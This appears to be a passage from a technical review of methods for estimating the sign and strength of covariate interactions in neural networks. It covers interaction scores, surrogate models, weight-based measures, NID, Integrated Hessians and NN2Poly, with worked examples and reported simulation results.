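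The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the output. In *Stata tip 134* (2019), Dow, Norton and Donahoe describe a case in which the probability of an outcome rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in one group and from 0.10 to 0.19 in another. The second difference is positive for the probabilities, zero for the logits and negative for the log probabilities.

### Twenty interactions among 100 covariates

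Shao and colleagues tested the interaction score on simulated patients with 100 covariates, 50 of them binary and 50 continuous between 0 and 1. The logit of the outcome was the sum of a constant, 100 linear terms, 20 squares and 20 products of two covariates. They drew the linear and square coefficients at random between −1 and 1 and the product coefficients between −10 and 10, so most of the interactions were much stronger than the main effects. They generated 50,000 patients and trained a network with ten hidden layers on 60% of them, using another 20% to decide when to stop training. On the last 20%, the network predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.950.

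They then computed three measures from this network and compared them with the true coefficients of the 20 interacting pairs. The global surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs.

| | Interaction score | Partial-dependence measure | Global surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.979 | 0.186 | 0.976 |
| Linear correlation (Pearson) | 0.863 | 0.484 | 0.889 |

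The partial-dependence measure did badly because it cannot be negative. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) designed it to measure interaction strength in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*. It holds x₂ at one value, computes the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve of x₁, and repeats this for other values of x₂. If the standard deviation changes with x₂, the pair interacts. The measure is the standard deviation of these standard deviations, averaged with the result of swapping the two covariates. A measure that is always positive gets the sign right only for positive coefficients, so its sign accuracy of 0.45 means that 9 of the 20 true coefficients were positive. A correlation with the absolute sizes of the coefficients would have been a fairer test.

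The measure can also miss interactions. In the running example with x restricted to −1 and 1, the curve of x rises by 2 in group 0 and falls by 2 in group 1. It varies equally in both groups, and the effect of g is equally large at both values of x. The measure is therefore zero, even though the interaction score is −2 for everyone who has one.

In other cases, the measure finds interactions well. Greenwell and colleagues trained a small network on 500 rows from the Friedman function with five irrelevant inputs added. The only interacting pair, x₁ and x₂, scored highest of the 45 possible pairs. They also compared the measure with Friedman's H-statistic on boosted trees trained on data from the same function. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes H as comparing the joint partial dependence of two covariates with their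 separate curves. Two pairs of irrelevant inputs had the highest H scores. This is probably because H is usually calculated as a share of the pair's joint effect, so a tiny interaction between two inputs that do almost nothing can score highly.

### Correct signs on interactions the network barely learned

A plot in the 2023 paper shows a weakness that the sign agreement does not capture. Shao and colleagues ordered the 20 true pairs from the most positive coefficient to the most negative and added 20 random pairs without an interaction. The five true pairs at each end had clearly larger scores than the pairs without an interaction, but the ten in the middle had scores close to zero, much like the non-interacting pairs.

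*Detection of Covariate Interactions by Deep Neural Network Models*, an earlier paper with the same design, reports that the 20 true coefficients had an average size of 4.85, while the scores averaged only 1.36. The average error was 3.49, exactly the difference between the two. This can only happen if practically every score lies between zero and the true coefficient, so the network underestimated practically all the interactions. The score did not cause the underestimation, because it returns the exact coefficients when applied to the true formula.

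Shrinking a score towards zero does not change its sign. If the true coefficient is 3 and the score is 0.1, the pair still counts as a full success for sign agreement. The signs of the ten middle pairs were all correct, which guessing would achieve about once in 1,000 attempts, so even the very small scores contained information about direction. The high rank correlation is also compatible with shrinkage, since it depends only on the order of the scores. The linear correlation was lower, as expected if the weaker interactions shrank more than the strong ones.

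Both papers report sign agreement only for the 20 pairs that truly interact. An analyst with real data doesn't know which pairs these are and has 4,950 scores to consider, nearly all of them nonzero. In the earlier paper, the 4,930 pairs without an interaction had scores with an average size of 0.08. If those scores were normally distributed around zero, more than 200 of them would be larger than 0.2 in size. The analyst couldn't distinguish a true interaction with a score of 0.2 from these, even though its sign is correct. Neither paper reports precision@k over all pairs, which would measure this problem.

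### The score applied to a true formula

The second simulation of Shao and colleagues leaves out the network. They computed the three measures directly from a formula with four covariates between −1 and 1:

logit = −2 + sin(πx₁) + cos(πx₂) + exp(x₃) + log(x₄ + 1.5) + 5x₁x₂ + 5exp(x₂)sin(0.5πx₃) − 10x₃x₄

| Pair | Interaction score | Partial-dependence measure | Global surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
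| x₁ and x₂ | 5.0 | 1.53 | 4.90 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 7.24 | 3.19 | 6.65 |
| x₃ and x₄ | −10.0 | 4.93 | −10.10 |
| The three other pairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.01 to −0.05 |

The proof already guarantees the interaction scores of 5, −10 and 0, because the first two interactions are plain products and the last three pairs don't interact. The partial-dependence measure is over three times as high for x₃ and x₄ as for x₁ and x₂, although the coefficient is only twice as large. The measure depends on main effects as well as the interaction.

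The pair x₂ and x₃ is more informative because its interaction is not a plain product, and its score varies from person to person. For four randomly chosen individuals, the score was 4.54, 7.88, 12.28 and 8.86. The population score of 7.24 is an average of such scores and depends on the reference. The published numbers match a reference of 0 for both covariates. With a reference of −1 for both, the average would be about 2.8 for the same formula and population. A study of this kind of interaction therefore has to use the same reference for the true effects and the estimates.

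Averaging can also cancel an interaction. For the function x₁²x₂ with a reference of zero, the score is x₁²x₂ / (x₁x₂) = x₁. If x₁ is evenly spread between −1 and 1, people's positive and negative scores cancel and the population score is zero. The individual scores still show the interaction, which is a good reason to plot them before averaging.

### Race interactions in dementia data

Shao and colleagues also applied the score to records of 500,000 Black and white US veterans aged 65 or older. The task was to distinguish the 88,027 patients who received a diagnosis of dementia within 10 years from those who didn't. The network had eight hidden layers and 29 inputs, among them age, body mass index (BMI), race and chronic conditions, and its AUROC was 0.740. The table shows four interactions with race, where a positive score means that the covariate raises the logit of dementia more for Black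 patients than for white patients, or lowers it less:

| Race with | Interaction score | Global surrogate | Partial-dependence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.057 |
| BMI | −0.53 | −0.68 | 0.045 |
| Depression | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.005 |
| Cancer | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.006 |

In this network's predictions, the risk of dementia rises faster with age for Black patients, and a high BMI is associated with a larger reduction in their risk. Shao and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported both patterns. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only two of the 24 race interactions they list, and nobody knows the true values.

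The sizes of the scores also need care when comparing covariates. Age and BMI, which have by far the largest scores, are the only continuous covariates in the data. The team rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, so a one-unit change in age covers the whole range of ages in the data, while a one-unit change in depression is the step from no diagnosis to a diagnosis. Measured per half of the age range, the score for age would be about 0.34.

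Some scores also come from very few people. A patient has a score for race and traumatic brain injury only if they are Black and have had such an injury. The data contain 345 patients with a brain injury, and about 9% of all patients are Black, so if race and brain injury are unrelated, the score of 0.09 is an average over roughly 30 people. The paper gives no confidence intervals and states that a new network trained on the same data would produce different scores.

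How patients were selected could also create an interaction. The comparison group contains only people who survived for 10 years without a diagnosis, which removes many of the oldest patients. If death rates at a given age differ by race, this requirement removes different shares of Black and white patients and can change how steeply risk appears to rise with age for each race. Even an interaction score computed perfectly from the network would include this distortion.

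### Fitting a simpler model to the network

A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to the network's outputs instead of to the recorded outcomes. To build a global surrogate with interactions, the analyst runs the network on many rows, records the logits and uses linear regression to predict them from the covariates and products of covariates. In the running example, a regression on x, g and xg fits the function perfectly, with coefficients of 1, 0 and −2. The network's outputs contain no noise, so any remaining error comes from behaviour of the network that the regression cannot express.

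In the simulation with 100 covariates, the surrogate's coefficients were almost the same as the interaction scores. It also gave the middle pairs values near zero, which is further evidence that the network had hardly learned those interactions. The two methods differ when an interaction is not a plain product. For x₂ and x₃ in the four-covariate formula, the surrogate's coefficient of 6.65 is close to that of the best-fitting product, while the interaction score of 7.24 is the average of the individual scores. Neither is wrong, but a single coefficient cannot show that the interaction varies between people. The methods differed more on the dementia data, where the surrogate's age interaction was 40% smaller and the interaction between race and cancer changed sign, although both of its values were close to zero.

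A surrogate doesn't have to assume a product. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, use an analysis of variance, the standard way to analyse experiments that combine several levels of several factors. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide each covariate into a small number of bins, for example five.
2. Fit a regression to the network's predictions with one term for each bin of a covariate and one for each combination of two covariates' bins.
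3. Apply the zero-sum rule from the previous section to the resulting tables.

Each pair's strength is the root mean square of the cells in its table. In the running example with x restricted to −1 and 1, every cell is −1 or +1, so the strength is 1. If the coefficient of xg were +2 instead of −2, every cell would change sign but the strength would still be 1, so an analyst has to read the direction from the table. Because the cells are squared, positive and negative values don't cancel, and the strength is nonzero even for interactions such as x₁²x₂, where the average interaction score and the coefficient of a product are both zero.

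Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five methods that estimate Shapley interaction values, which average second differences over sets of the other features. They treated the analysis-of-variance decomposition of the trained network as the truth, so the results measure how well each method describes the network and can't reveal interactions the network failed to learn. This choice also favours ORACLE, which estimates that same decomposition.

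The table shows how well each method ranked the strongest pairs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect top five (a measure called NDCG@5):

| Data | ORACLE | Best Shapley method | Worst Shapley method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, five two-level factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Noise of an aircraft wing section, five inputs | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| kin8nm, a standard nonlinear test dataset, eight inputs | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
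| Features from an image network | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Features from a text network | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The simulated data come from a formula with main effects and products of two factors. Kim and colleagues prove that ORACLE gives the exact coefficients of such a formula if the network has learned it perfectly, so ORACLE's perfect score is unsurprising. One of the Shapley methods nearly matched it. ORACLE's advantage on the wing data is uncertain. Five inputs form only ten pairs, so a top-five ranking is a lenient test. The 95% intervals also overlap almost entirely, at 0.69 to 1.00 for ORACLE and 0.59 to 1.00 for the best Shapley method.

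Kim and colleagues also addressed the problem of retraining by training two networks of different sizes on each dataset. They ranked the pairs using one network and checked the ranking against the interaction strengths in the other. On the wing data, ORACLE scored 0.96 and the best Shapley method scored 0.79. This suggests that the strongest interactions were similar in both networks and that the explanation methods cause some of the instability in explanations.

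The grid is ORACLE's main limitation. The surrogate treats the network's output as constant within a bin, so wide bins blur an interaction that changes quickly, but narrow bins leave few rows in each cell. On the wing data, the ranking score was 0.91 with three bins per input, 0.98 with five, 0.88 with seven and 0.85 with nine. Going from five bins to nine also raises the number of coefficients from 181 to 681. A simpler version that averages the predictions for each pair separately instead of fitting all pairs together scored 0.99 on the same data, compared with 0.91 for the full method.

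The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of covariates. For the 100 covariates in the simulation by Shao and colleagues, a grid with five bins for each continuous covariate would need about 31,000 coefficients, whereas a surrogate with one product per pair needs about 5,000. The image and text features in the table combine many internal signals of a network. Kim and colleagues suggest that bins along each feature fit them badly because the interactions are entangled and often involve more than two features. All five Shapley methods ranked the pairs of these features better.

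*META-ANOVA* (2024) screens the interactions before fitting the surrogate, which limits the number of terms. The resulting model is easier to estimate and read, but it will lack any interaction that the screening wrongly discards.

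## Reading effects from weights and derivatives

Second differences and surrogates need only a network's outputs. An analyst who has the network itself can also inspect its weights, and with one hidden layer these give the slope of the output exactly. Write wⱼₖ for the weight from covariate j to hidden node k, cₖ for the weight from that node to the output, and zₖ for the node's total input, including its bias. The slope of the output in covariate j is

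Σₖ cₖ · wⱼₖ · s′(zₖ)

where s′ is the steepness of the activation function s. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the slope of the logit. Differentiating again, in covariate i, gives the mixed second derivative

Σₖ cₖ · wᵢₖ · wⱼₖ · s″(zₖ)

where s″ is the curvature of s. The mixed second derivative is what the second difference becomes for very small steps, once it is divided by the two step sizes. For f = x − 2xg it is −2 everywhere.

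The sign of an interaction therefore depends on three weights and on the curvature of the activation function. An S-shaped function curves upwards in its lower half and downwards in its upper half, so the same node can create a positive interaction for one person and a negative one for another.

Several methods use parts of these two sums or extend them to deeper networks:

| Method | What it uses | Gives a sign? | Describes | Suitable networks |
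|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | Absolute weights | No | The whole network | One hidden layer, one output |
| Connection weights | Signed weights | Yes | The whole network | Feed-forward |
| Partial derivatives | Slopes at each row | Yes | One prediction, or an average | Any differentiable network |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Absolute weights | No | The whole network | Feed-forward |
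| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives between a baseline and the input | Yes | One prediction | Any, after smoothing ReLUs |
| Group expected Hessian | Second derivatives averaged within groups of rows | Only before the last step | The whole dataset | Bayesian, with smooth activations |
| NN2Poly | A polynomial approximation | Yes | The whole network | Feed-forward, with smooth activations and small weights |

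In a feed-forward network, signals pass from one layer to the next without loops.

### Garson's algorithm and connection weights

Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight method leave out the steepness s′ and use only the products cₖwⱼₖ. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, give both formulas. The connection-weight method adds the products over the hidden nodes:

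Cⱼ = Σₖ cₖwⱼₖ

Garson's algorithm, from 1991, takes absolute values first, turns them into shares within each node and adds the shares:

Gⱼ = Σₖ ( |cₖwⱼₖ| / Σᵢ |cₖwᵢₖ| )

These shares cannot be negative, so they give no direction, as noted in *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, a manual page for the R package NeuralNetTools. The package's page on the other method, *Variable importance using connection weights*, lists the sign as an advantage because positive and negative paths from the same input can cancel. It also warns against comparing values across different models.

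Whether paths really cancel depends on the activation function. Take two hidden nodes, both with an output weight of 1. The first receives x₁ + x₂ and the second x₁ − x₂:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Garson's share | 50% | 50% |
| Effect if the nodes are linear: 2x₁ | Slope of 2 | None |
| Effect if the nodes square their input: 2x₁² + 2x₂² | U-shaped | The same U shape |

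With linear nodes, the connection weights are exactly right, and Mendez and colleagues note that they then equal the coefficients of a linear regression. Garson's algorithm, however, gives half of the importance to an input that has no effect. With squaring nodes, Garson's algorithm correctly gives the two inputs equal importance, while the connection weights give x₂ no importance and x₁ a positive direction that it doesn't have.

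The missing steepness can also reverse a sign when the activation function is an ordinary S-shaped one. Consider a network with one input between −1 and 1:

f(x) = tanh(x) − 2 · tanh(x + 5)

The output rises over the whole range of x, with a slope of almost exactly 1 at x = 0, but the connection weights add up to 1 − 2 = −1, which suggests that it falls. The error comes from the second node's bias of 5, which neither weight method uses. This bias keeps the node's input between 4 and 6, where tanh is almost flat, so the node contributes almost nothing to the slope.

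NeuralNetTools applies connection weights to several hidden layers by multiplying the weights along every path. But deeper networks have more nodes that can level off or switch off. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that weight-based measures are unlikely to work well in deep networks, because an inactive node's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance.

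### A dispute over simulated data

Ecologists were early users of both methods. A 2003 review in *Ecological Modelling* compared several ways of measuring the importance of a network's inputs, but it used real data, so nobody could tell which method was right. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) repeated the comparison on simulated data with known relationships and added the connection-weight method. It measured how closely each method's ranking of the inputs matched the true one. Connection weights had an average similarity of 0.92, and the other methods ranged from 0.74 down to 0.28 for Garson's algorithm, the most common method in ecology at the time.

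Later simulations favoured different methods. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, randomized one input at a time and recorded how much worse the network's predictions became. On data with linear, nonlinear and correlated inputs, the method ranked the inputs correctly every time and performed at least as well as connection weights. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of most earlier comparisons and ran a new simulation, in which Garson's algorithm was preferable to connection weights in every sample.

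The example with two hidden nodes suggests one way both Olden and Fischer could be right. Connection weights do well when the network is close to linear over the range of the data, and Garson's algorithm can do better when effects are strongly curved. The definition of true importance also matters, because a U-shaped effect counts as important when measured by its size but not by its average slope. Ranking importance does not test direction, so the similarity of 0.92 is not evidence that connection weights get 92% of the signs right.

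Importance estimates can also change when a network is retrained. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, used 858 passengers' ratings of 12 aspects of the bus service in Granada. They chose the best of 30 network sizes and trained 50 networks of that size, which differed only in their random starting weights. The importance of the 12 aspects varied widely between these networks under all four methods they used. With connection weights and with partial derivatives, any aspect could have a relative importance anywhere from 0% to 100%. Averaging over the 50 networks made the four methods' rankings similar.

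### Slopes in place of weights

Partial derivatives restore the steepness that the weight methods leave out. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, describe an R package that computes the slope of the output in each input for every row of data. They tested it on a network with ten hidden nodes, trained on

Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ + 0.1 · noise

with three independent standard normal inputs, of which X₃ has no effect:

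| Input | True slope | Average slope in the network | Standard deviation of the slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2X₁ | −0.005 | 1.945 |
| X₂ | −0.5 | −0.486 | 0.067 |
| X₃ | 0 | −0.003 | 0.030 |

The average derivative recovers the negative effect of X₂. It is close to zero for both X₁ and X₃, and only the standard deviation shows that X₁ has a strong effect whose direction changes. The true slope of X₁ has a standard deviation of 2, so the network had learned almost all of that variation.

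Pizarroso and colleagues also compared the methods on a network that identifies iris species from petal and sepal measurements. The average slopes resembled the connection weights, and the root mean square of the slopes resembled Garson's shares. The second resemblance is plausible because squaring removes signs, as do the absolute values in Garson's method.

They argue that slopes are more robust than connection weights, which depend heavily on the number of nodes and the starting weights. To check this, they trained 50 networks of each of three sizes on the simulated data. The slope summaries hardly varied across networks with enough hidden nodes to predict well.

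This seems to contradict de Oña and Garrido, who found partial derivatives the least stable of their four methods. The difference probably comes from the data. The simulated outcome has very little noise and the inputs are independent, so networks that fit it well can't differ much. With satisfaction ratings from 858 passengers, networks can have much more varied slopes and still predict about equally well. Good prediction alone does not guarantee the right slope, as the earlier example of x − 0.02 · sin(100x) shows.

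### Why interactions arise at hidden nodes

Two inputs can interact in a neural network only if some hidden node receives signals from both and applies a nonlinear function to them. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so if x₁ and x₂ reached it through separate nodes, their effects would simply add. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) proves this and builds a method on it, Neural Interaction Detection (NID).

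In most trained networks no weight is exactly zero, so every pair of inputs meets at every node of the first layer. NID therefore scores how strongly they meet:

ωᵢⱼ = Σₖ aₖ · min(|wᵢₖ|, |wⱼₖ|)

The sum runs over the nodes of the first hidden layer. Because of the minimum, a pair scores zero at a node where either input has zero weight, however large the other weight is. The factor aₖ measures the node's influence on the output. The method computes it by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the node to the output and adding the products. With one hidden layer, aₖ is |cₖ|.

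Tsang and colleagues prove that aₖ is an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the node's value, provided the activation function is never steeper than 1. The bound needs absolute values, because signed paths might cancel for some inputs and not for others. But it discards everything that determines the direction of the interaction. The two nodes from the earlier example show this. They receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and square them, and only their output weights change:

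| Output weights | Function | Mixed second derivative | NID strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 4x₁x₂ | +4 | 2 |
| −1 and 1 | −4x₁x₂ | −4 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2x₁² + 2x₂² | 0 | 2 |

The strength is the same for a positive interaction, a negative one and no interaction. In the last row, the interactions at the two nodes cancel, but the strength doesn't reflect this because it is calculated from absolute weights. A ReLU network can approximate each square with several nodes, so it can have the same problem.

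Keeping the signs of the weights would not generally be enough to determine direction. It would give each node's direction in a network with a single layer of ReLUs, because a ReLU only bends upwards. With S-shaped functions or more layers, the direction also depends on the input.

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights reduces false interactions by pushing unimportant weights towards zero. A variant called MLP-M also reduces them by giving each input its own small network and adding the outputs of these networks to that of the main network. The small networks can learn the main effects, so the main network is less likely to build those effects out of interactions that cancel.

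### NID on ten known functions

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten formulas with ten inputs each and 30,000 rows, a third of them for training. The formulas mix products, exponentials, logarithms, roots and trigonometric functions, and some of the interactions involve three or more inputs. The networks had four hidden layers. The team scored all 45 pairs for each formula and computed the AUROC, counting every pair within a larger interaction as a true pair. The table shows the averages and four of the ten formulas:

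| Method | All ten | F₂ | F₄ | F₅ | F₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of variance | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| NID, ordinary network | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| NID, MLP-M | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The first two competing methods fit quadratic models, which cannot represent most of these formulas. RuleFit uses partial dependence to measure interactions. Additive Groves fits tree models with and without a given interaction and compares their errors.

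The separate small networks helped with F₂ and F₄, where the ordinary network had represented main effects as interactions. They hurt with F₆, which contains the square root of x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀². Three separate parabolas approximate this term well, so the small networks fit it and left no interaction for the main network to learn. The NID scores described the main network fairly, but that network lacked the interaction in the formula. Without F₆, the averages would be 0.94 for MLP-M, 0.92 for the ordinary network and 0.90 for Additive Groves.

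These results somewhat favour NID. The team chose the minimum over five other kinds of average because it recovered the most true interactions on the same ten formulas. They added noise only in a separate test of larger interactions, where NID was about as accurate as Additive Groves and far faster. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the scores show that NID finds interacting pairs but give no information about signs.

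For interactions of more than two inputs, NID takes the inputs with the largest weights at each node as a candidate group, instead of trying every possible group. It then adds the top candidates to an additive model one at a time until that model predicts as well as the original network. The approach struggles with interlinked pairs such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, where each pair of inputs interacts but the three don't interact as a group. A node that receives all three inputs looks much the same whether or not they interact as a group.

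### Integrated gradients applied twice

Janizek and colleagues object that two networks can represent the same function and differ greatly in their first layer, which changes NID's scores. Their own method, Integrated Hessians, depends only on the function. The integrated-gradients score of feature i is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again and ask how much feature j contributed to that score. For two different features, the result is

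Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x̃ + αβ(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The double integral is a weighted average of the mixed second derivative along the line from the baseline x̃ to the input x. The name comes from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. When i and j are the same feature, the formula has an extra term with the first derivative.

Janizek and colleagues prove that the scores have several properties, which they call axioms:

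- All the scores together, including those of features with themselves, sum to f(x) − f(x̃).
- The scores in one feature's row sum to its integrated-gradients score.
- Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ.
- Networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.

For x − 2xg at x = 2 and g = 1, with a baseline of zero, the scores are:

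| | x | g | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| g | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The row sums are the integrated-gradients scores. In the table, x has a positive score of its own, but its negative interaction with g cancels it, so the row for x sums to zero. A reader who saw only the row sums could conclude that x did not affect the output of −2.

Γᵢⱼ, like a second difference, can change sign when one of the two inputs is below its baseline instead of above it. Dividing by the two inputs' signed distances from their baselines corrects this.

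The diagonal is harder to interpret. Janizek and colleagues describe it as a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions. But g has a diagonal score of −1 here, even though it has no effect in this function when x is zero. The interaction term, −2xg, equals −4 at this point, and the method splits it equally among the four cells, so half of the interaction ends up on the diagonal. A nonzero diagonal score therefore does not prove that a feature has a main effect in the usual sense. If a feature interacts with nothing, however, its diagonal score is its entire attribution.

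### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

A ReLU, max(0, z), is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. A network of ReLUs therefore has second derivatives of zero at practically every input, however strongly its inputs interact. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either or both are 0. The second difference over these four points is 1, but a program that computes second derivatives returns 0.

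Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with the SoftPlus function

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

which rounds off the corner. The curvature that a ReLU concentrates in a single point is now spread over a short stretch around it, so the integral can pick it up. In the example, a very sharp SoftPlus gives an interaction score of about 0.17. The network needs no retraining. A larger β stays closer to the ReLU but makes the curvature narrower, and the calculation then needs more points along the line. The team proves for a one-layer network that the number of points needed grows at most with the square of β. In practice, fewer than 300 points were enough for the scores to sum to about the right total.

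Integrating along a line also helps with smooth networks whose output has levelled off. In the exclusive-or network from earlier, the output is flat around all four combinations of the two inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero. Integrated Hessians still gives the pair a score of −5.48 when both inputs are on, because the line from the baseline crosses the region where the output rises and falls.

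### How Integrated Hessians did on simulated data

Janizek and colleagues drew ten independent standard normal inputs and made the outcome a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions. They did this for five types of interaction: the product of two inputs, the larger of the two, the smaller of the two, the hyperbolic tangent of their sum, and the cosine of their sum. In the reported setup, a three-layer network's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true outcome.

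They then removed the interactions that a method scored highest in each row, retrained the network and measured its error. The faster the error rises, the better the method has identified the strong interactions. Integrated Hessians beat NID, the plain second derivatives at the input and two other heuristic methods for all five types. The 2020 preprint stated that Integrated Hessians outperformed every existing method. The 2021 journal version reports a tie with two much slower methods based on Shapley values. The team estimated that one of these slower methods would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 rows with 500 features.

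The preprint also mentions a more direct test comparing the scores with the true interactions in two synthetic datasets with five inputs. Integrated Hessians had consistently higher rank correlations with the true interactions than the other methods. The removal test measures whether a method finds strong interactions, but not whether it gives them the right sign. The network had also learned the formula almost perfectly, so the test provides little evidence about interactions that a network has learned badly.

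In one application, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells from patients responded to pairs of drugs. The network learned a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, meaning that the two together did less than their separate effects would suggest. Additional data from outside the training set confirmed that the interaction was negative.

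### Repeating the step for larger groups

Two applications of integrated gradients produce a score for every pair. The higher-order attribution of Butler and colleagues continues the repetition to groups of three features and more. This matters because pair scores alone cannot show whether a group of three is involved. Compare two functions at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero:

f = x₁x₂x₃

h = (4/9)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (1/9)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

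Both functions equal 1 there, and Integrated Hessians assigns 1/9 to each of the nine cells for both, even though f is a pure three-way interaction and h has none. A third application distinguishes them by giving the combination of x₁, x₂ and x₃ a score of 1/27 for f and 0 for h. The interlinked pairs that NID misidentifies would also score 0 in the third application.

However, the leakage into other cells gets worse. Each of the 27 third-order cells for f contains 1/27, and only six of them involve all three features, so less than a quarter of a pure three-way interaction appears in those six cells. The number of scores also grows quickly. With ten features, each prediction has 100 second-order scores and 1,000 third-order ones.

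### Averaging second derivatives within groups

Analyzing a whole dataset requires combining the second derivatives at many rows. In a plain average, positive and negative values can cancel, as the interaction scores for x₁²x₂ did in the previous section. Averaging absolute values avoids this but counts every small irregularity of the network as an interaction. If the true function is additive and the network's second derivative fluctuates between −0.5 and +0.5, the average absolute value is nearly 0.5 when the derivative is close to −0.5 or +0.5 at most rows.

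The group expected Hessian, which Cui, Marttinen and Kaski proposed for Bayesian neural networks, is a compromise between the two. It divides the rows into groups with similar inputs, averages the second derivative within each group, takes the absolute value and then averages over the groups:

Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |average of ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of rows in group m. The number of groups matters because opposite interactions cancel in a single group and can be missed, while with one row per group, irregularities count in full and can appear as false interactions. For x₁²x₂, the mixed second derivative is 2x₁. If x₁ is evenly spread between −1 and 1, two groups divided at x₁ = 0 are enough to prevent the cancellation. Their averages are −1 and +1, so the score is 1. The final score has no sign, but the signs of the group averages show where the direction changes.

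A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Each draw from this distribution is a complete network with its own score for the pair, and the spread of the scores indicates how certain the interaction is. If an interaction is positive in half the draws and negative in the rest, its sign is not worth reporting. De Oña and Garrido's 50 retrained networks are a cruder version of the same idea.

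Cui and colleagues report that their Bayesian method detects interactions better than non-Bayesian alternatives on simulated and real data. In the removal test of Janizek and colleagues, second derivatives at the input did worse than Integrated Hessians. That test used the derivatives at individual rows, not the group score, so it provides little evidence of how well the Bayesian method estimates average interactions. Like other methods that use second derivatives at the data points, the Bayesian method detects no interactions in ReLU networks and can miss them where the output has levelled off.

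### Turning the network into a polynomial

NN2Poly, the method of Morala and colleagues, produces something closer to a regression table. It replaces each activation function with a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function's value, slope, curvature and so on at zero. For tanh, the first terms are

tanh(z) ≈ z − z³/3

In the first layer, z is a weighted sum of the inputs. Substituting this sum for z and multiplying out turns each node into a polynomial in the inputs. The next layer takes weighted sums of these polynomials, and the method repeats the substitution, dropping all terms above a chosen degree. At the output, the whole network is one polynomial, with a signed coefficient for each input, power and product.

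A single node shows where an interaction coefficient comes from. For tanh(0.4 + 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂), the third-degree term of the Taylor polynomial for tanh contains x₁x₂ with a coefficient of −2 · 0.4 · 0.3 · 0.3 = −0.072. The exact mixed second derivative at zero is −0.059, so the sign is right and the size is about 23% too large. Adding the fifth-degree term changes the coefficient to −0.057.

The approximation holds only near zero, and further terms do not help beyond a certain point:

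| z | tanh(z) | Up to z³ | Up to z⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.667 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.667 | −3.308 |

At z = 2, even the sign of the Taylor approximation is wrong, so the method needs limits on the weights. If every input lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute weights into a node, including its bias, add up to at most 1, then z also stays between −1 and 1. The analyst has to impose this limit during training, so the method does not suit a network already trained without it. The limit also restricts which functions a network of a given size can learn, so a smaller approximation error may come with a larger gap between the network and the true process. Ordinary ReLUs are unsuitable because they have no Taylor polynomial at zero.

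In the earlier four-method comparison, none of the plots showed that X₁ lowers the outcome or that X₂ and X₃ interact positively. A polynomial that represented the network well would show both in the signs of its coefficients. It would describe the whole network, and inserting one row's values would give each term's contribution to the prediction for that row.

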